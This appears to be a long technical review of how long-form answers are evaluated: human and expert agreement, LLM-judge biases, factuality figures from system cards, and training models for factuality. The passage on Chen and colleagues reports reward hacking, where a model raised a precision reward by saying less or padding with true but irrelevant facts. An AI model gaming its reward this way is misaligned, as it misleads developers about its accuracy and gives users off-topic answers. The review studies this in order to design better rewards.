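RankGen, which scores how well an answer follows from the question, did worse on the expert pairs than a rule that always picks the longer answer. With only 129 pairs, each of these figures has a margin of error of about eight points, so RankGen might be as good as the rule, but the results don't suggest it is better. Even the GPT-3 model, trained on thousands of human preferences, scored only one point higher than the rule.

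QAFactEval, which generates questions from an answer and looks for matching answers in documents, was no better than guessing at overall preference on one set of WebGPT pairs and slightly better on the other. On 149 pairs for which people had judged factuality, however, it reached 69%, the highest of any metric. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{149}} \approx 0.038$$

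and the 95% margin is about twice that, or seven points either way. The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 76%. That is clearly better than guessing, but the next-best metric scored 65%, so QAFactEval's first place is uncertain.

"Factuality" in those 149 pairs also meant only faithfulness, because WebGPT's annotators judged whether the documents that came with an answer supported it. QAFactEval measures the same thing, so the result shows that it works for its intended purpose, but not that it can tell true answers from false ones.

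### What the experts valued

To find out what decided people's choices, Xu and colleagues analysed 50 explanations from their specialists and 50 from the crowdworkers who had judged WebGPT. The specialists mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the specialists' explanations and six of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers paid more attention to whether an answer was concise and specific, which they could judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

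The two groups judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were more than three times as long. Part of the difference may arise because people who write more mention more reasons.

The specialists often disagreed because they weighed these qualities differently. For example, one might reasonably prefer a road-salt answer that also covers corrosion and severe cold, while another might just as reasonably prefer two clear sentences about ice. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for several raters), was highest in history, at 0.65, and lowest in economics, at 0.40. Chemistry, law and computing had only one specialist each, so the 80% agreement figure does not cover those fields.

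An overall score for an answer hides the reason for a preference. In the comparisons of WebGPT's answers with human-written ones, people preferred the longer answer 52% of the time overall, 57% of the time for factuality and only 38% of the time for coherence. A metric that rewards length would therefore look slightly useful or harmful depending on which question the researchers had asked. Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score isn't meaningful, but that seems too strong, because people who agree 80% of the time must share some idea of a good answer.

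A metric can also agree with a specialist more often than the 80% rate at which specialists agree with each other. Suppose the specialists share a common view and each departs from it independently. To agree with each other 80% of the time, each must match the common view about 89% of the time. A metric that always gave the common view would then match a single specialist about 89% of the time.

### Rating answers one at a time

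Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate single answers for correctness and informativeness instead of choosing the better of two. Seven language models, mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, answered questions from three datasets: ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions; ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers; and WikiEval, which has factual questions about Wikipedia pages. People rated 2,079 of the answers and saw a reference answer beside each one.

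The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human ratings, averaged over the seven models. GPT-4o judged the answers with a short prompt and with a more detailed one.

| Metric | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | 0.15 | 0.14 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
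| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

These averages come from the published results for each model. The paper reports an average of 0.85 for GPT-4o with the detailed prompt on ANTIQUE, but this can't be the average of these results because the highest for any one model is 0.84. Xian and colleagues probably pooled the answers from all seven models, which raises the correlation if some models are much better than others.

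The LLM judge agreed with human judges far better than ROUGE-L did on open-ended questions, but ROUGE-L did slightly better on WikiEval, where a good answer can't differ much from the reference. A developer who tested metrics only on questions like WikiEval's might therefore choose ROUGE-L, which fails on most long-form questions.

A judge's scores can also correlate well with human scores but be generally higher or lower. On ASQA, most of GPT-4o's scores were around 3 while most human scores were around 5, and a shorter prompt raised GPT-4o's scores. A judge that always graded two points lower than people would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same grade. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges for this and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.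 Correlation may be enough for ranking models, but it isn't enough for applying a rule such as "reject answers below 4".

Even rankings can depend on a judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. On WikiEval, where the models' scores were close together, GPT-4o ranked its own answers fourth among those of ten models at a temperature of 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7. On ASQA, where the scores were far apart, temperature didn't change the order.

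### When the judge has a reference answer

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like those of Xu and colleagues are unreliable because the judges had no approved reference answer. Their benchmark supplies reference answers for 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, taken from Reddit and practice exams, and includes 7,323 comparisons of two answers. Experts checked that each reference answer covered the key points. Annotators then chose the answer that was more factual and complete according to the reference, or declared a tie.

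LFQA-E tests scoring with a reference answer, which should be easier than scoring without one, but the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. The main experiment tested 17 metrics, and an appendix added a few more. The table averages accuracy over the two languages. Because ties were possible, random guessing among the three options would score about 33%.

| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
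|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 61.6 |
| o1-mini | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 |
| ROUGE | 52.6 |
| Always the longer answer | 47.7 |
| FineSurE with GPT-4o | 45.4 |

The models almost never declared a tie. When people had called two answers equal, GPT-4o agreed in only 9% of English cases and 15% of Chinese ones, and no other model in the main experiment did better. But ties explain only part of the models' disagreement with people. When Fan and colleagues excluded ties, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about six points, to 63.9%.

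Most of the other errors came from misjudging which points mattered or failing to penalize irrelevant and false details. In one example, about how police track down a fugitive, GPT-4o marked an answer down for mentioning credit cards, saying the reference had called this method ineffective. The reference printed in the paper doesn't mention credit cards.

Different judges also made different mistakes. On the English questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.43 between GPT-4o and o1-mini but only 0.06 between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with similar accuracy. The lower figure is close to the 0.09 expected on a two-way choice when two judges are each right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated. If the errors are unrelated, a vote among several judges should be more accurate than any one of them.

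Fan and colleagues also tested newer models on the expert comparisons from 2023. GPT-5 agreed with the specialists 68.9% of the time, GPT-4o 70.0% and Qwen2.5-32B 74.2%. Picking the longer answer had agreed with them 68% of the time. There are too few pairs to rank these models, but GPT-5 did not clearly improve on picking the longer answer. The most likely explanation is that the specialists' choices were in large part a matter of taste, which a more capable model can't predict any better.

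Length had a very different effect in LFQA-E. On the English questions, which came from the same Reddit forum as many of the 2023 ones, the longer answer won only 43% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Much of the difference is probably due to the annotators' task. They looked for the key points in the reference and treated the rest of an answer as surplus, whereas the 2023 specialists had no such list and could reward extra explanation. Both groups were experts, so a figure for agreement with experts means little unless the reader knows what instructions they followed.

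### A linear model on nine features

The largest collection of preferences about long answers is LFQA-HP-1M, in which Jahan and colleagues gathered 1.3 million comparisons covering about 300,000 questions. Most of the comparisons come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. An answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but got a higher score. This rule allows for the extra time that earlier answers have to collect votes, but nobody compared the two answers side by side, and voters may have rewarded a joke or an opinion they shared.

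Jahan and colleagues sampled about 5,000 comparisons and scored every answer on nine features. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies the difference between two answers on each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that people preferred the first answer.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
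| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

This model predicted the preferred answer 68.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got 68.3%, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and GPT-4o 69.4%, or 69.8% with definitions of the nine features in its prompt. The number of errors reported for each judge implies a test set of roughly 1,370 comparisons and a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so none of these differences is meaningful.

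Language models calculate six of the nine features, which makes the result less surprising. They grade coherence, completeness, fluency and relevance, detect examples, and check factuality with VeriScore. The linear model therefore still relies on LLM judgements, which it combines in a simple way. Its advantage is that a developer can see how much each feature contributed to a verdict.

Relevance has a negative weight in the regression, which Jahan and colleagues attribute to wordy answers that score well for relevance but that people dislike. The weight is at least as likely to be negative because relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness. When features rise and fall together, a regression can give one of them a large positive weight and another a negative one, even if people value both.

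All the judges scored near 70%, which suggests that the data limits how well they can do. If votes are a noisy record of quality, no judge can predict them reliably. But these judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so a stronger one might do somewhat better.

### Position bias

An LLM judge has a position bias if it favours whichever answer comes first, or second. Researchers measure this by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A judge without the bias picks the first position half the time.

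*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges departed from choosing each position half the time. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose the same position about 69% of the time. Small and cheap models generally had the most bias. A gap near zero doesn't prove that a judge is reliable, because a judge that chose at random would also have one.

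The direction of position bias also varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the judges on average favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, found the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 908 comparisons where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second text both times in 794 and the first text both times in one. A developer therefore can't correct for position bias with a standard adjustment and has to run each comparison in both orders.

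Asking about one quality at a time doesn't remove the bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, the bias was stronger for relevance and truthfulness than for overall quality, and the judges were less consistent (62% for each, compared with 70%). This may be because two answers often differ less on a single quality than overall, so irrelevant cues have more influence.

Jahan and colleagues measured position bias by how much accuracy changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Accuracy fell by about two points for Gemini and Llama and hardly changed for GPT-4o. This measure probably understates the bias, because verdicts that become wrong cancel out verdicts that become right.

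Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used a better measure of how much the order of the answers biases a judge. A judge may change its verdict merely because it sees the same prompt again, so they subtracted the rate of such changes from the rate of changes after the answers were swapped. If a judge changed 12% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a repetition, the bias would be three percentage points. They tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly affected the 2026 judges.

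But the same study found position bias in all eight of the "typed decision models" it tested. These models return a probability for each answer without writing any text, and they cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 LLM judges. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. So a developer who switches to these cheaper judges can bring back biases that the best models have mostly lost.

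### Length bias

Length bias is harder to establish because a longer answer may be better. Jahan and colleagues examined cases where a judge disagreed with people. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements, or 59%, compared with 57% for Gemini and 54% for Llama. But these shares also depend on how often people preferred the longer answer. If people mostly preferred the shorter one, a judge that made errors at random would still choose the longer answer in most of its disagreements.

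*PRIMEAPE* avoids this problem by looking at pairs of answers that people called ties. When the judge picked a winner anyway, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a judge unaffected by length. The figure ranged from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish. But two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured long answers slightly less than people did.

Xian and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer answers, and they describe it inconsistently. They write in their introduction that the judges show no significant length bias, but in their conclusion that the judges tend to favour longer answers. The judges gave long answers fewer low scores, a pattern the researchers didn't find in the human ratings. On ANTIQUE, scores also rose more steeply with length for LLM judges than for people. The conclusion fits these results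 better than the introduction does.

Xian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, when used as judges, each gave its own answers a higher win rate than the other two did, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. Using a judge from a different company than any of the models being tested avoids this bias.

### Inconsistent triples and altered answers

A judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three answers can fit them. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of the triples they could test for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, and in a larger share of the triples they tested, because they left out some that couldn't form a cycle. Gemini's choices were therefore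 far from random, but its rate is high enough to matter when comparing only a few models. Grading each answer separately makes cycles impossible, because numerical scores can always be put in order.

Jahan and colleagues also altered the answers in ways meant to preserve their meaning. One program, TextFooler, replaced important words with synonyms, and another, DeepWordBug, introduced small spelling errors. Each program chose its changes to mislead a small classifier, and the researchers then gave the altered answers to GPT-4o. In relative terms, the synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%. The spelling errors lowered it by 10.7%, which would take it from 69% to about 62%.

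They treat the drop as a weakness of the judge, but a reader might also think less of an answer with misspelled words. People judged only the clean versions. The synonym test is fairer in this respect, and GPT-4o's verdicts held up well on it. Testing whether judges notice errors would require changing an answer's meaning, for example by replacing "lowers" with "raises" in the road-salt answer.

### Reports of several thousand words

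Most of these studies used answers of no more than a few hundred words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* compares judges with experts on longer outputs, such as research reports and scientific surveys. Given only a plain prompt, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, had an average accuracy of 61%, and GPT-5.2 had 46%. A judgment counted as correct only if it matched the experts' exactly, including on ties, so a judge that gave many reports the same grade would lose accuracy even if it never ranked a worse report above a better one.

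Giving the judge model extra material didn't always help. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the content of scientific surveys. For Qwen3-Max, reference material raised its average from 58% to 67%. A developer can't assume that a more detailed prompt will improve a judge, and needs some expert judgements of the actual task to test it against.

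People also find such comparisons hard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while the LLM judge agreed with a single expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. This fits the earlier calculation that a judge can match individual experts more often than they match each other. But with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the result doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. It does show that a low agreement rate on reports may reflect disagreement among the experts rather than errors by the judge.

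### Preference and truth

People agree more when they judge a single property that evidence can settle. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, experts marked free-form answers as correct or incorrect. The first two experts agreed on 91% of 925 answers, and an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the experts' consensus 89% of the time. The 2023 specialists agreed 80% of the time when choosing the better answer overall. The two studies used different questions and answers, so the difference in task doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is what one would expect if judging correctness depends less on taste.

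A method can agree well with human judges on whether documents support an answer and still agree poorly with them on overall preference, as QAFactEval did. FineSurE, which Fan and colleagues group with FActScore, scored below the length rule on LFQA-E, even though it used GPT-4o. These results show that overall preference is the wrong test for a method that checks facts, not that the methods check facts badly.

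Preference is a poor standard for truth. Someone who doesn't know that road salt fails in severe cold may well prefer an answer that says it works at any temperature, because it sounds more useful. A judge that made the same choice would be scored as correct. In LFQA-HP-1M, factuality had a weight of only 0.05. The weight could be low because factuality was measured inaccurately or because most answers were about equally accurate, but there is little evidence in the data that people reliably vote for the more accurate answer. Jahan and colleagues themselves warn against treating the preferences as absolute truth.

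Experts are better judges, but when asked a general question, they can still choose a clearer answer over a more accurate one. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by asking experts to quote any false statement, explain why it was wrong and link to a source if they could. Those notes are more useful for testing a fact-checker than the experts' final choice between answers A and B.

Human judges can also assess something other than what the metric is meant to measure. The labels used to test SAFE showed only whether Wikipedia supported a claim, and the rankings used to test DebateQA reflected more than diversity. To validate a metric for truth, researchers need people to check each claim against the same evidence the metric uses, and to record separately whether they liked the answer.

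## Using the scores to compare and train models

Companies that release language models often publish system cards, which describe how they tested the models and what risks they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included error rates from checking the claims in long answers. Researchers also use such scores to train models. Training requires a more reliable score than reporting does, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the score rewards by mistake.

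### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI tested its models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and an evaluator model with web access checked the answers for major and minor errors.

| Subject model | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major error (%) | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
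| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model made fewer errors by saying less. The share of incorrect claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, but its answers also contained 13% fewer correct claims. For gpt-5-thinking, the share was 65% lower than for o3, and its answers contained only 6% fewer correct claims, so saying less explains little of its improvement.

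To check the evaluator, people independently judged claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and found that the evaluator tended to catch errors people had missed. But 75% is low if the checked claims were a typical sample, because most claims were correct and an evaluator that accepted everything would probably have agreed with people more often. The figure would be more impressive if the sample contained many suspected errors.

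OpenAI also tested the models on the LongFact prompts, with o3 as the evaluator, as it did for FActScore's biographies. The error rates, from OpenAI's chart without browsing and its chart with browsing, were lower than for biographies:

| Subject model | Concepts, no web (%) | Specific things, no web (%) | Concepts, web (%) | Specific things, web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
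| o3 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | 1.3 | not given | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.1 | not given | not given |

As OpenAI emphasizes, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on LongFact without web access. On these prompts, GPT-5 mostly removed a weakness of o3 and o4-mini.

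Error rates near 1% also make it hard to tell good models apart on LongFact, and a low rate there doesn't imply a low rate on harder tasks. Human Progress reports a test in which GPT-5, writing literature reviews without internet access, got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o.

### What the system cards of late 2026 report

By September 2026, OpenAI had moved to a different test. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then had Astra answer instead. It measured whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings.

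Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list only this test under hallucinations. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on prompts about medicine, law and finance.

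Flagged conversations contain real questions that are hard enough to separate current models. OpenAI warns that the error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. The way OpenAI selects them can also distort comparisons between models. If an old and a new model each get ten questions in 100 wrong, but a different ten, a test made up of the old model's ten failures would give the old model an error rate of 100% and the new one 0%, although they are equally accurate. The real effect is presumably much smaller, since the flagged errors come from several earlier models and a model doesn't always give the same answer.

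Users also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks why people salt roads and is wrongly told that salt works at any temperature will probably not object.

Counting answers that contain any error, as OpenAI now does, favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 10% of answers with ten claims contain an error, compared with 39% of answers with 50 claims. Reports of the error rate should therefore also give the number of correct claims, as OpenAI's 2025 chart does.

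Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists different tests, which cover factual hallucinations in English and other languages, responses to questions with false premises, and whether pressure makes a model assert things it believes to be false. According to hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, but Anthropic had made this test harder, so the figure isn't comparable with those in its earlier cards, and even less so with OpenAI's results on flagged conversations.

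### Why the same model gets different scores

A score means little outside the test that produced it, as OpenAI's own figures for gpt-5-thinking show. In the GPT-5 card, 4.5% of the model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. According to the website Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card put the same model's error rates at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers, although both tests used prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations and an evaluator that could search the web.

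OpenAI probably changed the prompts, how finely the evaluator divided answers into claims, or what counted as a major error. A later version of the model might explain part of the difference, but it would be odd for one model to improve so much on one measure and get so much worse on the other.

GPT-5.2 got 0.8% of claims wrong and made major errors in 5.8% of answers. These rates were 27% and 21% lower than those of gpt-5-thinking in the same test. Comparing them with the figures in the original GPT-5 card would suggest instead that GPT-5.2 had cut incorrect claims by 82% but made major errors more common.

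Results from different research groups vary even more. Bouchard and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's biographies against Wikipedia and found that 35% of the claims failed, while Jafari and colleagues used different evidence from Wikipedia and found that 87% failed. Differences in prompts could not plausibly explain a gap that wide.

Wanner et al. and Min et al. found that changing only the splitter or only the evaluator can move a model's score by several points. The score also depends on the search tool and the date, because different tools return different pages and a correct answer can go out of date before someone scores it again.

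Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, awards points for each criterion an answer meets, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters that a model's answers average above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with an average of 2,313 characters, and Astra scored 56.9 with an average of 1,760. The adjustment lowered GPT-5.5's score to 56.5 and raised Astra's to 58.3, putting Astra ahead. OpenAI also corrected Astra's published health scores in September 2026 because it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

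A developer who wants to compare a new model with an old one should have both answer the same prompts and score the answers in the same run. Saving the search results with the answers would let others repeat the scoring with another evaluator and the same search results, even if the web has since changed.

### Turning scores into preferences

A program that can score answers for accuracy can also produce training data. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to a prompt, then estimated how truthful the claims in each one were, either by checking them against reference texts, as FActScore does, or by using the model's own confidence in them. In each pair of answers, they marked the one with the higher average truthfulness as preferred, without human labelling. The checks were needed only during training.

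They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer to the prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a fixed copy of the original model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47 if training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3.

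Like factual precision, an average over claims doesn't reward detail. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that in many earlier studies, training for factual precision tended to make answers shorter and less detailed.

The pairs can also be unreliable. *FLAME* (2024) scored ten biographies of each person with FActScore and used all 45 possible pairs except ties. A biography that scored 0.80 was therefore preferred to one that scored 0.79, although the evaluator's errors can easily be larger than that difference.

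DPO also makes everything in the preferred answer more probable, including its false claims. If the road-salt answer, with three of its four claims supported, were preferred over a worse one, training would reinforce its false claim that salt works at any temperature. *Mask-DPO* (2025) prevents this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

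### What happens when precision is the reward

With DPO, researchers usually prepare the pairs before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and an evaluator scores each one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta applied this to long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025. Their model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those with rewards above the average of the four more probable and the others less probable. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, would count as +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15.

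The researchers wanted to improve reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and which did badly in their tests. On average across six sets of prompts, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. The figure was 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for its counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models were trained on mathematics and code with too little attention to factual accuracy.

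Chen and colleagues found that a model could raise a precision-based reward by writing less, or by writing about something else. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats the original model's answer})$$

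$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims, both from VeriScore. The logarithm rewards detail, but each additional fact adds less. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if an LLM judge rates the answer better than one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The judge and VeriScore can each catch problems the other misses. VeriScore accepts a true claim about immigration law even if the question was about something else, while the judge is given the question but has no documents to check the claims against. The judge's weakness showed in tests of existing models, where a GPT-4o judge preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen's 68% of the time, although a much smaller share of QwQ's claims were supported.

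The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward. The table averages the results over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
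| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who reported only precision and the number of supported claims, the usual way to avoid rewarding short answers, would have picked this model as the best.

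Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed, though the researchers had feared it would. The "+1" in the formula may be part of the reason. They added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives an answer with one claim, which is supported, a score of 0.50, and an answer with 50 claims, all supported, a score of 0.98.

The paper's main results come from the version with precision and the judge, which has no separate reward for detail. It raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The gains varied by prompt set. Precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4% on LongFact and from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies, where more than half of the claims still lacked support.

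A DPO version reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Comparing the two training methods this way is unfair because the researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision without using a judge. A model trained online for precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%. The main model's win rate was 16.6 points higher than the DPO version's, so about 11 of those points came from adding the judge and about six from everything else, including the switch to online training.

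The judge's preference adds only 0.1 to the score, so padding can still raise the total. The road-salt answer would get 3/5 for precision, or 0.70 in total if the judge preferred it. Adding four true but irrelevant claims would raise the precision part to 7/9, or 0.78, so the total would rise even if the judge no longer preferred the answer. The judge's preference matters more for a longer answer. If 30 of 40 claims are supported and the judge prefers the answer, the total is 0.83. Adding ten irrelevant facts would lower it to 0.78 if the judge then stopped preferring the answer.

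Increasing the weight on detail also makes less certain claims worth adding. For that longer answer, with $\lambda = 0$, adding a claim raises the expected reward if it has at least a 73% chance of being supported. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold falls to 65%. This fits the last row of the table, where the model made many more supported claims but also more unsupported ones.

### The cost of checking claims during training

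Online training needs a score for every answer before it can continue. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so checking four answers to each of 3,920 prompts one after another would have taken 22 days. Chen and colleagues ran the model calls in batches and the searches in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds per answer, or less than 22 hours in total. The online training used 72 H100 graphics chips, 32 of them only to extract and verify claims, even though the subject model had just 8 billion parameters. If the training answers had about 40 claims each, like those in the final tests, the run also needed more than 600,000 searches.

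*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does some of this work before training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question, which the evaluator reuses for every new answer. It also adds a reward for readability and general quality and a penalty for long or repetitive answers, whereas Chen and colleagues had experimented with a bonus for detail. Reusing a checklist takes less work than searching repeatedly, but the checklist is also a kind of reference answer, and any gap in it affects every answer to that question.

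### Do the gains survive a different evaluator?

A model trained against one evaluator may learn that evaluator's quirks instead of becoming more accurate. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues used different scoring models in training and in the final tests. During training, Llama 3.3 70B extracted and verified the claims, and Llama 3.1 8B acted as the judge. In the final tests, VeriScore's original fine-tuned models checked the claims, and GPT-4o was the judge. The gains therefore don't depend on the errors of one evaluator model.

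But both evaluators follow the VeriScore procedure and rely on web search, so an error that many websites repeat could be rewarded in training and also pass the final test. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the researchers acknowledge that training might have adapted the model to the kinds of answers VeriScore scores highly. They had no one check the answers by hand because of the cost. At the roughly $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid, checking a few hundred answers would have cost far less than the training hardware and provided much better evidence.

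A cheaper alternative is to score the trained model with a method that works differently. *Mask-DPO* used both FActScore and a sentence-level checker called ANAH-v2, and also tested the model on biographies, which were outside the training domain. If precision rises under both methods, the improvement is less likely to be an artefact of either, although two automatic methods can still make the same mistake.
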